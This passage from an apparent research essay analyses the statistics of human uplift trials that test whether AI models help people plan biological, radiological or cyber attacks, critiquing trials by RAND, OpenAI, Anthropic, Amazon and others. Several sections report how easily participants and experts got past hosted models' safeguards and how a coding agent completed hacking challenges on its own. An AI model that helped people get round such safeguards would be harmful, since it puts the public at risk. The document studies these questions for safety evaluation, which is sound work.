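The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the points on the normal curve that correspond to a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.

Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with web search, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, and the new model doubles that to 13.2%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356, or about 320 people per arm. If instead 10% succeed with the existing open model and 12% with the new one, a plausible gap between two open models, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,840 people per arm.

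| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and a model that doubles success | 6.6% and 13.2% | 320 |
| Existing open model and new open model | 10% and 12% | 3,840 |
| Tuned version alone and tuned plus base, from the fraud example | 19.0% and 19.2% | 606,000 |

The comparison that matters most for the release therefore needs about twelve times as many people as the one with web search, or 7,680 in its two arms alone. If the same share of invited people took part as in Gupta and colleagues' study, the researchers would have to invite about 100,000. If each participant spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the total would be 1.2 million hours. No feasible trial could detect the two extra frauds per thousand that the base file added to the tuned one.

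Researchers who only want to detect a doubling over web search or the hosted model could put about 320 people in each of those arms and keep 3,840 in each open arm, which reduces the total from 15,360 to 8,320.

Researchers can also choose the wrong sample size if they misjudge how hard the task is. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with web search and 40.4% with AI. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. The task proved much harder, and at the success rate they saw in the web-only arm, their trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Larger pilots would help, and one practitioner suggested first running AI agents through the tasks to find faults cheaply.

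#### Getting more information from each person

Recording how far people get, instead of only whether they finish, can make a trial more sensitive. If people's performance follows a normal curve and the best 10% succeed with one model and the best 12% with the other, a trial that scored the underlying performance would need about 1,380 people per arm, compared with 3,840 for a trial that recorded only success or failure. The drawback is that a model might help people through the early steps without helping them finish.

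Giving each person several tasks also reduces the number of participants needed. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, that number falls from 3,840 to about 1,080. But each task must then be short, which rules out much of what makes real misuse difficult.

Having each person work first without the model and then with it removes differences between people from the comparison, but it also gives them more time on the task. Gupta and colleagues had part of their sample write a plan on the first day and revise it with a model on the second. No group revised its plans without a model, so the improvement includes whatever people would have gained from a second day's work alone. A sound version of this design would randomise the order or give some people a second day with web search only.

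Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks. The prediction formula would have to come from many human trials, but they found only nine public evaluations of people using models on harmful tasks, and four of those gave no figure for the uplift.

### Differences, ratios and zero baselines

A rise in the success rate from 10% to 12% is a risk difference of 2 percentage points, or 20 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, and a risk ratio of 1.2. The ratio alone doesn't show the starting rate, so a trial report should give both success rates.

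The ratio of success rates is undefined when nobody succeeds in the baseline arm. Suppose none of 100 people succeed with web search and three of 100 succeed with the new model. The ratio is then 3% divided by zero. A common fix is to add half a success to each arm, which gives a ratio of 7. Adding a tenth of a success instead gives 31, so the result depends mostly on an arbitrary choice.

The risk difference is still 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8. The evidence is weak, because if the model made no difference, all three successes would fall in the same arm about a quarter of the time. Success may also be possible in the group that had none in 100 attempts, since a group of that size would have no successes more than a third of the time if its true rate were 1%. Researchers who find an infinite ratio should therefore run a larger trial before concluding that the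 model has created a new ability.

### Showing that a model adds little

Developers usually want evidence that a release adds little risk, but a non-significant result does not provide it. Such a result means that the trial did not find convincing evidence of a difference, which can easily happen when the difference is real and the sample is small. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes confusing this with evidence of no difference as a persistent problem across the sciences. With the median sample of 110 people split into two arms, a trial would miss a doubling of success from 10% to 20% about two times in three.

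Running the trial again does not necessarily help. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise projects that counted a second non-significant result as a successful replication of the first, since researchers can virtually always get one with small enough samples. Reflection AI's trial illustrates the danger, as the company concluded that its model gave no material uplift after finding no significant difference from Kimi K3 in a small sample.

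An equivalence test places the burden of proof on the claim that any effect is too small to matter. Medical researchers use it when they expect two treatments to work about equally well. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of comparing a simpler operation with the standard one. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen limits.

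Suppose researchers decide that an increase of 3 percentage points would matter. In a trial with 1,000 people per arm, 10.0% succeed with the existing open model and 10.2% with the new one. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to 2.4 points, so the trial supports the claim that the new model adds less than 3 points. With 100 people per arm and 10% success in both, the interval runs from −7 to 7 points, so the trial cannot rule out an increase from 10% to nearly 17%.

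A safety decision depends only on the upper limit, so a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is enough. If the true success rate is 10% with both models, researchers need about 1,240 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 3 points, 2,780 to rule out 2 points, and 11,130 to rule out 1 point. Researchers must base the limit on an estimate of harm and fix it before they see the results, because otherwise a developer could pick a limit that its model passes. Even with a sensible limit, small increases can add up over several releases.

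Poor execution also makes an equivalence test easier to pass, because the arms become more alike if participants don't try, ignore their model or secretly share one. A web-only arm can help reveal this problem, so it is worth keeping even in a trial whose main purpose is to compare two open models. If neither model beats web search, even though other evidence suggests that AI helps with the task, the trial was probably too insensitive, and the similar results for the two models are weak evidence about the release. Non-use also shrinks the effect of being offered a model, so researchers who want to support a claim of safety should check that the effect of using it stays below the limit too.

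### The dispute over error rates

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should worry more about missed dangers than false alarms. They want at least 95% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because strict ones can hide real risks. A false alarm might delay a safe model for some months, whereas a developer cannot recall weights that turn out to be dangerous.

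*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the usual 0.05. The paper's reasons are that early studies set precedents for a young field and that researchers have many opportunities to adjust their analysis until something looks significant. The guidelines would relax the threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Any trial large enough to compare two similar open models would qualify for this if it was preregistered.

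Both proposals are expensive, and they cost about the same:

| Threshold | Power | People per arm, 6.6% and 13.2% | People per arm, 10% and 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 320 | 3,840 |
| 5% | 95% | 530 | 6,350 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 540 | 6,510 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 800 | 9,690 |

A trial with enough participants could have both a low risk of false positives and a high chance of detecting a real effect. When the sample size is fixed, reducing the risk of false positives makes real effects harder to detect. With 320 people per arm, lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% cuts the chance of detecting a doubling from 80% to about 50%.

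A high power figure is also of little use without the effect size it refers to. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial with 53 people per arm would have 95% power to detect a fivefold increase, but only about 21% power to detect a doubling, which would be disastrous for a common crime such as fraud.

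Gupta and colleagues used a much stricter rule for declaring uplift. They required a statistically significant difference after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and an improvement of at least 10% of the scale. Both had to hold for people who wrote plans with the model from the start and for those who revised existing plans. If each of the two tests had 80% power, the chance of passing both would be between 60% and 80%. The rule reduces false alarms, but it could miss a model that helps only people starting from nothing.

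Some correction for multiple comparisons is reasonable in a four-arm trial. If all the tools were equally useful, testing all six pairs at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a fifth of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a difference between 10% and 12% would require about 5,920 people per arm instead of 3,840. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming the comparison between the two open models as the main one in advance and treating the others as supporting evidence.

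Much of the dispute disappears if the developer has to show that a release adds little misuse. In an equivalence test, the significance threshold limits the chance of declaring a dangerous model safe, which is the error that worries Vaccaro and colleagues. A strict threshold of 0.5% would make the test more cautious about releasing weights. Ruling out a 3-point increase at that threshold, with 80% power, would take about 2,340 people per arm, compared with 1,240 at a 5% threshold.

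## Trials scored on written plans and computer tasks

There appears to be no published trial in which any participant used an open base model. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, and Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of people using models on harmful tasks. Neither list includes such a trial. Most of the existing trials compare hosted models with web search. These comparisons can measure what people gain from AI in general, but not what a new set of weights would add to the open models people already have.

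The results still matter for open weights, because an adapted base model would probably help people in much the same ways as a hosted model of similar ability. Trials on paper or at a computer are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials, so there are more of them.

### Early trials with models from 2023

In one of the first randomised trials, RAND, a US research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the web alone and others with the web and a language model. The teams with models did slightly worse, and Vaccaro and colleagues put the ratio of their viability scores to those of the web-only teams at 0.94. The p-value was 0.64, which means if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

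RAND had only four to six teams in each condition. A trial comparing two conditions with five teams each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average team with a model does better than about 98% of the teams without one. RAND could therefore have missed a large effect. The models it tested also dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about models released since.

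OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

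On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and people with GPT-4 worked no faster.

The biologists may have gained more accuracy than the students because they knew better how to use GPT-4's answers. The difference could also have come from the model, since OpenAI gave the biologists a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions and gave the students ordinary GPT-4. Testing both versions in both groups could have separated the effect of expertise from that of missing refusals, the more important of the two for open weights.

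### The dispute over OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold for statistical significance and on how large a gain has to be to matter.

With 25 people per arm, OpenAI had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, such as five measures in two groups of people, would raise that threshold to about 1.1 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues count the trial among the underpowered designs that dominate the field.

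Skipping the correction has a drawback too, because two groups, five tasks and five measures allow 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, testing each at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average.

OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was a sufficient test, because nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. It also tried using an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as the threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not statistically significant either, and OpenAI admitted that it was unsure how meaningful they were. A threshold like this makes sense if only nearly complete instructions are dangerous, but it counts an improvement from 7 to 8 as a new threat while ignoring one from 3 to 7.

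### Meta's tests of an open model

Vaccaro and colleagues summarise two trials in which Meta tested Llama 3, whose weights it released openly. In one, 62 volunteers from within Meta attempted hacking challenges both with and without the model. In the other, Meta compared plans for chemical or biological attacks written by people with and without the model. Neither trial showed a significant effect.

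If everyone in the hacking trial worked without the model first, any improvement in the second stage may have come partly from practice in the first. Meta's volunteers may also have been more comfortable with computers than most would-be hackers.

Of the nine trials, only these tested an openly released model. Their baseline was people without a model, so they could not measure how much Llama 3 added beyond what open models already on the internet provided. Meta also published a base version of Llama 3, but Vaccaro and colleagues list no arm that used it.

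### Anthropic's uplift ratios

In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial with a structure close to the one needed to decide whether to release base weights. It divided 30 experts into three arms of ten and had them answer questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The models were a safety-tuned version of Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of refusals on the same underlying model. Anthropic found no significant uplift, but with ten people per arm the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

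Anthropic's best-known figures come from a 2025 trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Gupta and colleagues report that each group had only eight to ten people.

A ratio from such a small trial is unstable, partly because it depends heavily on the control group's average. Suppose people with a model score 63% on average and people without one score 25%, a ratio of 2.5. If one or two unusually good planners had raised the control group's average to 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1. If that average had been 20%, the ratio would have been 3.2. Both models are compared with the same control group, so a low control average makes both look more dangerous.

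The ratios for the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 varied considerably between trials. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic reported a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for it in one planning trial and a non-significant 1.5 in the next. On a virology task in a later trial, the ratio was 1.32. Opus 4's ratio also fell, from 2.5 on planning to 1.82 on the virology task. The order of the models stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company that set a limit at a ratio of 2 could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

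The result was statistically significant for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. Each test compared one model with the control group, so this difference does not show that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did. Eight to ten people per arm are far too few to compare the models with each other.

### Novices answering biology questions

Anthropic's trials were small, but they contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) designed a trial with more people, more time and several models. They recruited 57 biology novices and gave them problems from eight collections of test questions and computer tasks. In the control condition, participants could search the web but not use AI. In the other condition, they could also use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other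 hosted models, with up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. The gain is still large, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

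On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts using the web scored 22.2%. But the comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

In one task, people with models did no better than people without them, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the key scientific paper for that task, and they suggest that this changed the task from finding the literature to interpreting it. If they are right, much of the measured gain came from finding information, and people who already have a good source would gain less. But part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to help, which might also explain the result.

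Models working alone usually outscored the novices who used them. On a test of laboratory methods, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices did better than the models on a very hard general test, but a few novices had found its questions posted online.

#### Ten people and most of the answers

The total of 57 people makes the trial look larger than it was. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, supplied all the answers for six of the eight collections, about 40 each. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on the remaining two collections and typically completed one task each. Collecting more answers from each of the ten estimates their performance better, but it can't show how much novices in general would vary.

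Most of the ten were staff paid by the hour. Some participants in the trial had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so although they were novices in biology, they may have gained more than ordinary beginners would.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the programmers to a condition, but had the other ten alternate between working with and without models. Alternating balances out differences between people and gradual improvement over the two months. But someone could learn a method from a model one day and use it without the model the next, which would make the measured gain too small.

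#### Safeguards that hardly slowed people down

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. If the safeguards on hosted models are this easy to get past, a base model's lack of refusals would add less to misuse than one might expect.

The figure is rough because it depends on automated coding of what people chose to write in their notes. That coding recorded at least one model refusal for 24.7% of people with models, but also for 22.1% of the control group, who had no models. Someone might also have given up on a forbidden question without mentioning it.

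The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for a longer piece of writing. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people would have succeeded without AI. If 10% would have succeeded with the internet alone, an odds ratio of 4.7 implies that 34% would with AI. If 40% would have, it implies 76%, less than twice as many.

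### Amazon's trial of 527 people

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran by far the largest trial of written plans. They report 527 participants, though the group sizes in their results add up to 531. They tested a model before its release, with different participants writing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans.

Each domain had three groups. One spent a day planning with a search engine, and another did so with the model. The crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.

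Only the radiological plans met Amazon's standard for material uplift. The company then trained the model further on the relevant requests and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

High-quality answers did not guarantee uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological cases they rated, but chemical plans showed no material uplift. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would have considered the two domains equally worrying.

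#### How people joined the groups

Gupta and colleagues call their own trial randomised in a table of earlier studies, but they describe no random procedure in their account of the method. They say only that they tried to give the three groups similar proportions of people at each level of experience with language models.

Groups balanced on one characteristic can still differ on others. For example, if people who could spare two days were more likely to join the crossover group, that group might also have been more motivated. The problem is probably less serious than if participants had chosen their own tools, but because we don't know how they were assigned, we can't rule out that some of the difference between groups was there from the start.

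#### The second day

The crossover group worked for six hours on the first day and four on the second, and no group revised its plans without the model. If a second day with a search engine would have raised a score by 6% of the scale and the model added another 5%, the total of 11% would meet Amazon's requirement of a 10% improvement, although the model's 5% alone would not.

Amazon's figures are weak evidence that the extra day mattered. Experts on terrorist operations estimated the chance that each plan would get as far as delivering the weapon. The table shows their average estimates for two groups that used the model.

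| Domain | One day, with the model | Two days, with the model on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 21% | 28% |

Both groups had the model, so access to it cannot explain the gap. The extra time is the obvious possible explanation, although people who start without a model may also think harder about their plans. Technical experts, however, rated the two groups almost the same in chemistry and biology, and rated the two-day radiological plans lower, at 17% compared with 28%.

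Amazon's decision rule also required the model to help people who planned with it from the start, so extra time alone could not have produced a finding of material uplift. Extra time could still have decided the result in a domain that passed the first-day comparison. It also makes near misses, such as an improvement in the operational side of the chemical plans, hard to interpret.

The requirement of a 10% improvement creates a different problem when success is unlikely. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the increase would have been too small to count. A rise from 3% to 7% would more than double the chance of delivery, yet Amazon would have recorded no material uplift on this measure. The model could still have met the standard through a large gain in accuracy or completeness.

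### Hacking trials in 2026

In hacking, researchers can check whether someone has broken into a practice system, so they don't need experts to guess whether a plan would work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use hosted models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Everyone attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack.

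Most effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill. An 18-point effect would be important if it were real, but the trial was too small to show whether it was. If 20% of novices finish without AI and 38% finish with it, a trial needs about 96 novices per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This trial had about 78 people per arm, including the technical participants.

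The harder chains provided even less evidence about whether one tool is better than another, because almost nobody completed them with or without AI. The models helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only finishers can also understate AI's benefit. If AI helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times count only in the AI arm.

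Refusals seem to have been a bigger obstacle than in the biology trial. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. An open base model would not have caused these delays, so the trial may understate what a hacker could do with an equally capable open model. It is unclear by how much, because the participants might have lost more time getting a base model to answer properly.

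#### How quickly the result aged

The trial's findings were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out computer tasks itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while people in the original trial had eight hours and often failed. The researchers used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when the program got stuck.

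This was a test of models rather than a trial with people, but its results are an unusually direct guide to what people could do, because anyone who can install the program and describe the target can have it carry out most of the task. Participants who used chatbots had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves.

GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so people with suitable software and enough computing power could probably have solved many of the same challenges with open weights that summer. A trial comparing a new open model with GLM-5.2 would need harder challenges, because if nearly everyone succeeds with both models, the result can't show which is more dangerous.

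#### A competition with the opposite pattern

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained substantially from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants.

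The two results may be compatible. A beginner may benefit from having a chatbot explain the basics but fail to supervise an agent. The competition is also weaker evidence, because the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in skill, motivation or money. For example, a strong team that built its own AI agent might have won without it.

### The trials compared

The table sets out each trial's baseline and its most important weakness.

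| Trial | People | Model and baseline | Outcome | Result | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Models of summer 2023; web search | Viability of plans | 0.94 times the baseline score; p = 0.64 | Four to six teams per condition |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4; web search | Marks for written answers | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10; not significant | Biologists and students used different versions |
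| Meta, hacking | 62 | Llama 3; no model | Completion of challenges | Not significant | Practice may affect the comparison |
| Meta, chemical and biological | Not disclosed | Llama 3; no model | Ratings of plans | Not significant | Undisclosed sample size |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 | Two versions of Claude 3; no model | Accuracy of answers | Not significant | Ten people per arm |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; web search | Marks for plans | 2.53 and 1.70 times the baseline score | Unstable ratios |
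| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several hosted models; web search | Correct answers | About 5% without models, over 17% with them | Ten people gave most of the answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Leading models; web search | Feasible protocols | 4.7 times the odds | Gain depends on the unaided success rate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Unreleased model; web search | Ratings of plans | Material uplift in radiological plans only | No group revised its plans without the model |
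| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Hosted models; no AI | Completed attack chains | Mostly not significant | Almost nobody finished the harder chains |

The largest gains were on the test questions and the written protocols. The trials also differ in their models, participants and marking, so these results don't establish that AI helps people more with knowledge than with planning. RAND used models from 2023, while Zhang and colleagues used 2025 models that were much better at biology.

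### Scoring plans that nobody carries out

Nobody carries out the plans, so someone has to estimate whether they would work. In Amazon's trial, technical and operational experts read the same model-assisted biological plans and estimated the chance that each would cause mass casualties. The technical experts' estimates averaged 2.6%, and the operational experts' averaged 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure for their threshold, but nobody can check which group was more accurate.

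Both groups of experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties, which Amazon defined as at least 100. None of the 42 real radiological plots in the database Amazon consulted had caused that many. With a 21% success rate, about nine of them would have. The participants' plans may have been better than the real ones, but a discrepancy this large is a good reason not to treat the ratings as probabilities or multiply them by a number of attackers.

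Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the scores themselves. If an expert is too optimistic about every plan, the error affects people with and without the model, and much of it cancels out unless the model changes how the plans are written.

Models tend to write at length, and a longer plan can look more complete. OpenAI noticed this when people with GPT-4 scored higher for completeness, and pointed out that people using the internet may not write down every detail they find. In the biology trial, people with models wrote answers about 38 words longer and used more step-by-step lists. Markers can also recognise who used a model from such habits, even if the researchers have hidden the names. Amazon told its experts not to mark a plan down for being brief if the author could probably have filled in the details. That reduces the bias towards length, but the experts then have to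 guess what the author knew.

Scoring written plans can also make it hard to see which stage matters most. Amazon's experts rated each stage assuming that all the earlier ones had succeeded. This shows where the model helps, but a large improvement at one stage is worth little if people almost always fail at another. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of passing one stage and a 2% chance of passing the next. Raising the 60% to 80% increases the chance of passing both from 1.2% to 1.6%, while raising the 2% to 4% doubles it to 2.4%.

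The UK AI Security Institute checked its marking method by testing selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory. This is the best available check for procedures that are safe to carry out. It confirms that a protocol can work, but a novice may still be unable to follow it. Hong and colleagues had people do the laboratory work themselves and found no significant gain in completing the whole set of core tasks.

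Plan scores can also understate how much a model helps. Someone carrying out a real project can return to the model whenever something goes wrong. That help may matter more than a better plan, but a trial that ends when people hand in their plans does not measure it.

### Hosted models as stand-ins for open ones

Of the trials in the table, only Meta's tests of Llama 3 used models that people could download. This causes several errors in estimates for open weights, some making the estimates too high and others making them too low.

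Hosted models are usually stronger than the open models available at the same time, so their results can overstate what an open release would add. Their safeguards can make the results understate it, as the refusals in the hacking trial show. Companies can remove those safeguards for a trial, as OpenAI did for the biologists in its trial and Anthropic did with its helpful-only model. A model without trained refusals is a reasonable stand-in for a tuned open model whose refusals have been removed, but a poor one for a raw base model, which also lacks training in following instructions.

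Better safeguards on hosted models will make results from them less informative about open ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two hosted models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a reliable way past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. Safeguards for open models improved much less. How easily novices got help from hosted models in 2025 may therefore no longer be a good guide to how much an open release adds.

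The cheapest improvement would be to add open-model arms to trials that researchers already plan to run. The added arms would require more participants and technical support, but could use the same tasks, graders and web-search arm. An arm with the best existing open model would be useful even before there was a new base model to test, because later trials could use its results to judge how hard the tasks were.

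### Undisclosed methods

Readers often can't tell which of these problems affect a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine evaluations, of which four came without a sample size and only OpenAI's included its data. Gupta and colleagues give a sample size for one of those four, eight to ten people per condition. They also cite a review in which no developer's model report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

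Some secrecy is justified, because a list of tasks with a detailed marking scheme could help someone plan an attack. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and marking scheme for that reason, but it published the number of people in each group, the average scores and the limits of its design. Sample sizes and success rates don't help anyone misuse a model, and without them nobody outside the company can tell whether a non-significant result is reassuring.

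Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes run a secure registry for such trials. Researchers would submit their plans before collecting data, and independent reviewers with access to the sensitive details would check the methods. Without seeing the tasks, the public could then learn whether a company had kept to its planned outcome measure and sample size.

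## Trials in a working laboratory

Epoch AI argued that the usual tests of biological risk miss important physical bottlenecks, and that answering the sceptics will probably take trials in which people do the physical work. One such bottleneck is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to tell from the look of a sample that something has gone wrong. If most novices would fail without this knowledge even when they have a good written plan, a model that supplies only text will add little to biological misuse, whether a company hosts the model or publishes its weights.

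Of the published laboratory trials, only one seems to have had more than ten participants.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a US research non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area for the trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. About four in five were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use web search alone and 77 to use web search plus hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

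Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were a warm-up, three core tasks and a final measurement. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a suitable procedure and choose their own supplies. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which arm of the trial each sample came from.

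Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Web search | Web search and models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Final measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. Five people finished all three core tasks with web search and four did with models, for a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

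The clearest sign of a benefit was on the first core task, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and the p-value fell to 0.025. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, so the usual two-sided tests would about double these p-values. Leaving out people who stopped coming also weakens the randomisation, because those who gave up with a model may differ from those who gave up without one.

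The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design, and an independent statistician carried out the randomisation. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the third core task after the trial ended, but before they learned who had been in which arm.

### What nine successes can rule out

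Only nine people finished, so the main result depends heavily on luck. Three more successes in the arm with models would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.38. The trial is therefore not evidence that models hinder novices.

The trial rules out a large benefit in percentage points, but not as a ratio. The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, which the interval excludes. But that gain is also a risk ratio of 2.15, which lies well inside the interval for the ratio. Models might therefore still have doubled the number of novices who succeed, because doubling a low success rate adds only a few percentage points.

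The planning error came mostly from two of the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had estimated a success rate for each task from pilot simulations and then combined the rates.

| Core task | Web search, planned | Web search, actual | With models, planned | With models, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Second | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Third | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

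Their estimate for web search on the first task was almost exactly right. On the other two tasks, they expected more than three times as much success as people achieved. They also expected models to help most on the second task, by 27 points, but that was the only task on which people with models did worse.

Because of the error, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

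Outsiders made similar mistakes. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report predictions that 77 people made before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% with web search and 27% with models. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Knowing how to do the work did not seem to help people predict how novices would fare.

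### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues had planned to test each outcome separately, but low completion rates made those tests weak. Afterwards, they looked for a way to analyze all five tasks together, which had 279 successes in total instead of nine.

Their analysis treats the effects on the five tasks as related but not identical, and allows for some people being more skilled than others. It pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of all five, and pulls hardest where the data are thinnest. For a typical task of this kind, including one that was not in the trial, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range, and there is about an 86% chance that models help at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result only by coincidence.)

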